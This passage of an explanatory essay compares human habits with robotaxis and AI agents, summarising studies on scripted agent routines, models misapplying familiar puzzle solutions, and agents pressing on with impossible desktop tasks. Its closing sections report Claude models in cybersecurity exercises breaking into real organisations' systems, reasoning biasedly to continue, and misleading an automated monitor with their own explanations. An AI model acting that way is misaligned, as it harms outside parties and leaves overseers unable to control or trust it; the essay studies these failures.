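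The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons resembles the tracing condition, since nobody can properly understand the possible effects of a weapon they can't predict. The ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that met both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

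InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want countries to be ready to negotiate outside this framework. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated that way in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it, and they are the ones resisting binding rules now.

### How far machines resemble habits

The accidents support much of the parallel between habits and machines. Like the woman at the junction, MCAS and the Cruise taxi each ran a script when its cue appeared, although the reason for running it was absent. In both kinds of case, a good record was misleading because it predated the change in the situation. The remedies are similar too. Boeing made the cue more reliable by comparing two sensors, and Waymo gave its cars information about the change.

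But people have a safeguard that these machines lacked. If King and Carruthers are right about the relevance network, a scream from under the car would get a distracted driver's attention even if she had never practised responding to one. The Cruise taxi could respond only to what its engineers had taught it to detect. More capable AI may reduce this difference because it can respond to a much wider range of events, but someone still has to make sure it gives enough weight to the right ones.

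Machines also affect many people who want different things, whereas whether a habit conflicts with its owner's goals depends only on how she ranks them. This difference hardly matters in the Cruise accident, since nobody wanted the car to drag the woman. It matters more in the power cut. A car that waits at a dark junction protects its passenger from a collision and Waymo from the blame for one, but it may delay an ambulance for a patient who never agreed to rely on robotaxis. Waymo could not settle how to weigh these interests by reflecting more, because they do not all belong to Waymo. Regulators and voters have to decide, and the department that votes on its corridor lights is too small and too united to be a good model for how they should do it.

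The largest difference is that every copy of a machine can make the same error at the same time. Suppose 800 human drivers each have a 1% chance of blocking a junction on a given day, and their mistakes are independent. On average, about eight of them will block a junction each day, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 800 robotaxis share a flaw that is triggered by a rare condition, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The average is still eight a day, but on 99 days no junction is blocked, and on the other day all 800 cars block one. A city's emergency services could deal with eight blocked junctions a day much more easily than with 800 at once.

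Real drivers are much more independent of one another than robotaxis are, though the difference is one of degree. Drivers learn the same rules and often share the same training, as the police officers who carried both a gun and a Taser did, and robotaxis do not all meet the same conditions. Still, one woman's move across town affected only her own drive home, whereas airlines had about 390 planes with the same version of MCAS when regulators grounded them.

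Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Cruise could replace the pull-over routine in 950 cars with one update. Sending new instructions to 950 drivers wouldn't remove a habit, because habits fade slowly through disuse and can return when a driver is tired. The same update could also put a new mistake into all 950 cars, so companies often try a change on a few vehicles first. This works for faults that show up in ordinary driving, but a trial of a few cars over a few weeks is unlikely to include a citywide power cut.

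## AI agents that follow saved or learned routines

A robotaxi pulls over because its engineers wrote a script telling it to. An AI agent built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) can instead work out new steps for each request, so it has a better chance of adapting when the usual steps would do harm. But some developers now want agents to turn the tasks they repeat into fixed scripts.

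### Why developers save routines

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, call this "skill habit formation". They work for Pheo, which has a commercial interest in the idea. Their main argument for it is that it makes agents more consistent. They had four models write database queries to answer 42 questions, such as how many orders a customer had placed, and asked each question three times. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same query all three times for 26 of the 42 questions, and the other three models did so for only 11 to 13.

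Many of these differences must have been harmless, because differently worded queries can return the same number. The models got all three attempts right on 76% to 86% of the questions. Still, an auditor who has to approve an agent's work would rather check one query than three. The agents were also wasteful. In three of the four models, reasoning made up more than 95% of the generated text, although the plan hardly changed between questions.

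In Weber and Taneja's proposal, an agent searches the record of its past work for a procedure it keeps repeating and saves that procedure as a script, with blanks for details like names and dates. A *guard* then checks whether each new request fits a script. If it does, the guard fills in the blanks and the script runs. Otherwise, the agent reasons through the request step by step, which is slower.

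If the guard rejects a request that the script could have handled, the agent wastes some computing. If it accepts one that the script can't handle, the user gets a confident wrong answer without the reasoning that might have exposed the problem. Weber and Taneja therefore design the guard to reject doubtful cases. They also keep the reasoning process running for rejected requests, so that developers can withdraw a bad script immediately.

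In a separate test, they ran 456 requests through the guard five times each, and for each request it chose the same script and filled in the same details every time. On questions worded like the ones the scripts came from, the scripts were at most five percentage points less accurate than any of the four models. They also used 14% to 56% fewer tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI. This saving covered the cost of creating a script after 7 to 53 uses, depending on which model the script replaced.

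### What the guard lets through

The first guard looked for exact phrases. When Weber and Taneja reworded 40 questions, it matched none of them, which was safe but made the scripts useless. They replaced it with a small language model that interpreted each question's meaning. This guard accepted 39 of the 40 and got one of those wrong, an error rate of 2.6%, though with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. The error was on a question about how many "product-category" support tickets staff had resolved. The guard searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product", so the script returned 0 instead of 19.

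Weber and Taneja then wrote 80 harder requests, close to the limits of what the scripts could do. The guard accepted 50 and got 13 of them (26%) wrong. In nine of those 13, it chose the right script but filled in a wrong detail.

The main check on a new script compares the script's steps with those the reasoning agent took, but ignores names and dates. It therefore can't detect a script that takes the right steps with the wrong name or date. The check would have missed 11 of the 13 errors, however strict it was.

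Some errors were completely regular. In all 51 cases where a script needed the first day of the following month, the guard supplied the last day of the current one. A company that relied on such a script for its monthly sales figures would leave out the last day of every month. Regular errors can also be harder to notice. If a reasoning agent gives two different totals for the same question, the user knows that something is wrong, but the script would repeat the same wrong total. Regular errors are easier to correct once someone has found them, however. When Weber and Taneja told the program how the script would compare the dates, it got all 51 right.

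A guard can also become less safe as developers add more scripts. Weber and Taneja varied the number of scripts from 5 to 30 and included some questions that no script could answer. The guard wrongly accepted 18.8% of these questions when it had at least 20 scripts and one of them closely resembled the question. It made no such errors when only one of these conditions was true. A set of scripts that was safe may therefore need retesting after developers add another, and Weber and Taneja's system does not yet do this.

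### Testing whether a script still has a purpose

None of these tests examines what happens when the user's aims change. Weber and Taneja propose testing this with outcome devaluation, which psychologists use on rats and people. The system would periodically simulate a situation in which the script's objective had lost its value, and check whether the agent stopped using the script. They call a routine that carries on "compulsive" and one that stops "healthy". They have not reported any results from such a test. Their terms differ from those of many psychologists, who treat carrying on after devaluation as the mark of a habit.

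Suppose an agent runs a saved script that emails a reminder to every customer whose payment is a week late. During a postal strike that delays cheques, the manager decides that reminders would only annoy people. The script has blanks only for names and amounts, so it can't take account of this decision. The agent will stop only if the guard has information about the decision, but the guards in the database study checked only whether a request matched a script. To pass the devaluation test, a guard would need information about the company's current aims as well as the wording of the request.

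### Familiar problems with a changed condition

An agent can also follow routines that its language model learned during training. The model learns which solutions commonly go with which problems, and it may apply a familiar solution to a problem that only looks familiar.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The researchers changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the riddle no longer needed a trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

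The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised a riddle, by giving it the beginning and asking for the rest. Models did better on riddles they had memorised more fully, but worse on altered versions of them. This resembles a strong habit in a person. But the models had to answer without first reasoning at length, as many of them can, so the test doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

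*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of extended reasoning using 164 altered maths problems and puzzles. Many included an explicit statement that the usual solution did not apply. For example, the researchers altered a classic puzzle about how fast a rabbit population grows by adding that the rabbits were permanently infertile. One model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

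People in the time-pressure experiments replaced an old response more easily when they had longer to prepare. In several of these models, extended reasoning had the opposite effect:

| Model | Puzzles correct without extended reasoning | Puzzles correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-32B took the new condition into account early in its reasoning in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles, but it often drifted back to the familiar solution as it continued. Cutting the reasoning short is a poor remedy. On problems from a mathematics competition, a tight limit raised the model's accuracy on the altered versions from 30% to 51% but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%.

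A model may have good reason to suspect a mistake when a famous puzzle contains one odd word, because users make typos. To test whether this suspicion explains models' wrong answers, Jang and colleagues added hints that the wording was correct and that the model should follow it. The most effective hint raised accuracy on the altered competition problems from 30% to 43%, so suspicion of a typo probably explains some of the wrong answers but not all.

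These models are now old, and the puzzles are very different from everyday work. But *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports similar failures across eight kinds of instruction that contradict what models learned in training, and calls the tendency "cognitive inertia".

### Carrying on with an impossible task

Some agents can click, type and change files on a user's computer, so their mistakes can do more harm than a wrong answer to a puzzle. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In 30 of the tasks, the instructions were contradictory or impossible. One task was to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. Another was to set aside 20,000 gigabytes on a disk that held 54.

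A language model then judged from the record of each attempt whether the agent had intended to go ahead despite the problem, and whether it had done so. On a sample of 48 attempts, the model's verdicts matched those of human judges about 94% of the time.

On the contradictory and impossible tasks, the agents intended to go ahead 87.4% of the time and succeeded 28.9% of the time. The success rate is low partly because nearly half of these tasks were impossible to complete. Failed attempts could still do damage. Some agents that tried to set aside the 20,000 gigabytes left the simulated computer unable to start. Across all 90 tasks, which also included ambiguous instructions and harmless requests that became harmful in context, the agents intended to go ahead 80.8% of the time and succeeded 41.3% of the time.

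The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Across all the tasks, an instruction to pause and reflect before each step reduced the share of cases in which Claude Opus 4 intended to go ahead from 63.3% to 21.1%, and the share for GPT-4.1 from 84.4% to 44.4%.

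Only some of these failures look like habits. In some cases, the agent reasoned only about where to click, never about whether to continue. Agents did better when told to reflect, which fits this explanation. In other cases, the agent had identified the problem. o4-mini wrote that opening the files to everyone was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then used the insecure one anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 described the 20,000-gigabyte request as unrealistic but reasoned that it should proceed because the user had asked. That is closer to excessive obedience than to a slip. The user who wanted to protect her files had specified a method that would defeat that purpose, and the agent should have asked her about the contradiction.

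### A learned routine or a wrong goal?

An agent that carries on when it should stop may be following a routine, or it may be pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Researchers studied the second possibility in 2022 under the name *goal misgeneralisation*. A system with this fault keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In the best-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind stressed that this can happen even if developers reward exactly the right thing, since reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward throughout training.

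Outcome devaluation alone would not show whether this agent had a routine of running to the right or a goal of reaching the end. If the researchers made the coin worthless, it would keep running in either case. They would learn more by blocking its usual path to see whether it found another. There is also a third possibility, that the agent has the right goal but a false belief about its situation. In simple cases, the three explanations predict different behaviour:

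| Test | Fixed routine | Wrong goal | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the intended result worthless | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| Block the usual way | Gets stuck | Finds another way | Finds another way |
| Tell the agent the fact it has missed | Carries on | Carries on | Changes course |

Real agents will not always fit one column. The game-playing agent jumped over obstacles it had never seen before, so any routine it was following was flexible. An agent may also have several goals and give one too much weight.

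### Models that were told they were in a simulation

These distinctions matter for a series of incidents that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed in September 2026. In four cases, a Claude model was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a setup error, it did. Each time, the model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

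Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that they were closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise. On that view, the models had followed a reasonable routine after its main assumption had become false. In September Anthropic withdrew this judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and to recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

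In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its steps.

The researchers also edited what the model had seen during the incident and restarted it from points in the record. This is a little like outcome devaluation, except that the edits added a possible harm instead of making the prize less attractive. At one point, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of attempts, and in 88% when given stronger evidence. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, and in 22% of the attempts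 with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Recklessness describes this behaviour better than a fixed routine or a false belief does. The model spent most of the session finding ways round obstacles, which a fixed routine explains poorly. It also often continued after acknowledging that it might be wrong, so a false belief is not enough to explain what it did.

One result does resemble a slip. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within its scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The reminder was still true but had less influence, much as Norman's intention to stop at the fish shop could fade before he reached the turn. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in the two other incidents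 it studied in depth. The model kept pursuing the task even as its steps changed.

Those two incidents need somewhat different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. A false belief therefore explains more of its behaviour, though it was careless not to check. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. In a rerun, researchers told this model that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken down, an option it had not had before. It then gave up every time within four steps of finding that its original target had gone.

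Training may have contributed to the false assumption. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may tend to conclude that it is in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 correctly judged that its surroundings were simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. But this behaviour became less common as training went on, and the company found no single cause.

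Anthropic found a partial remedy in training models on tasks that had become impossible and rewarding them only for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few such tasks but released a version trained without them, partly because staff found the released version much more usable. The company now considers this a mistake. In simulated exercises based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real system.

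Anthropic was studying its own products in this research, and it relied heavily on other AI models to classify what its models did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents too. Outside checks are especially useful here because a model's biased reasoning can also mislead its supervisor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the record of the Mythos 5 incident, but about 50% when the company removed the model's own explanations.
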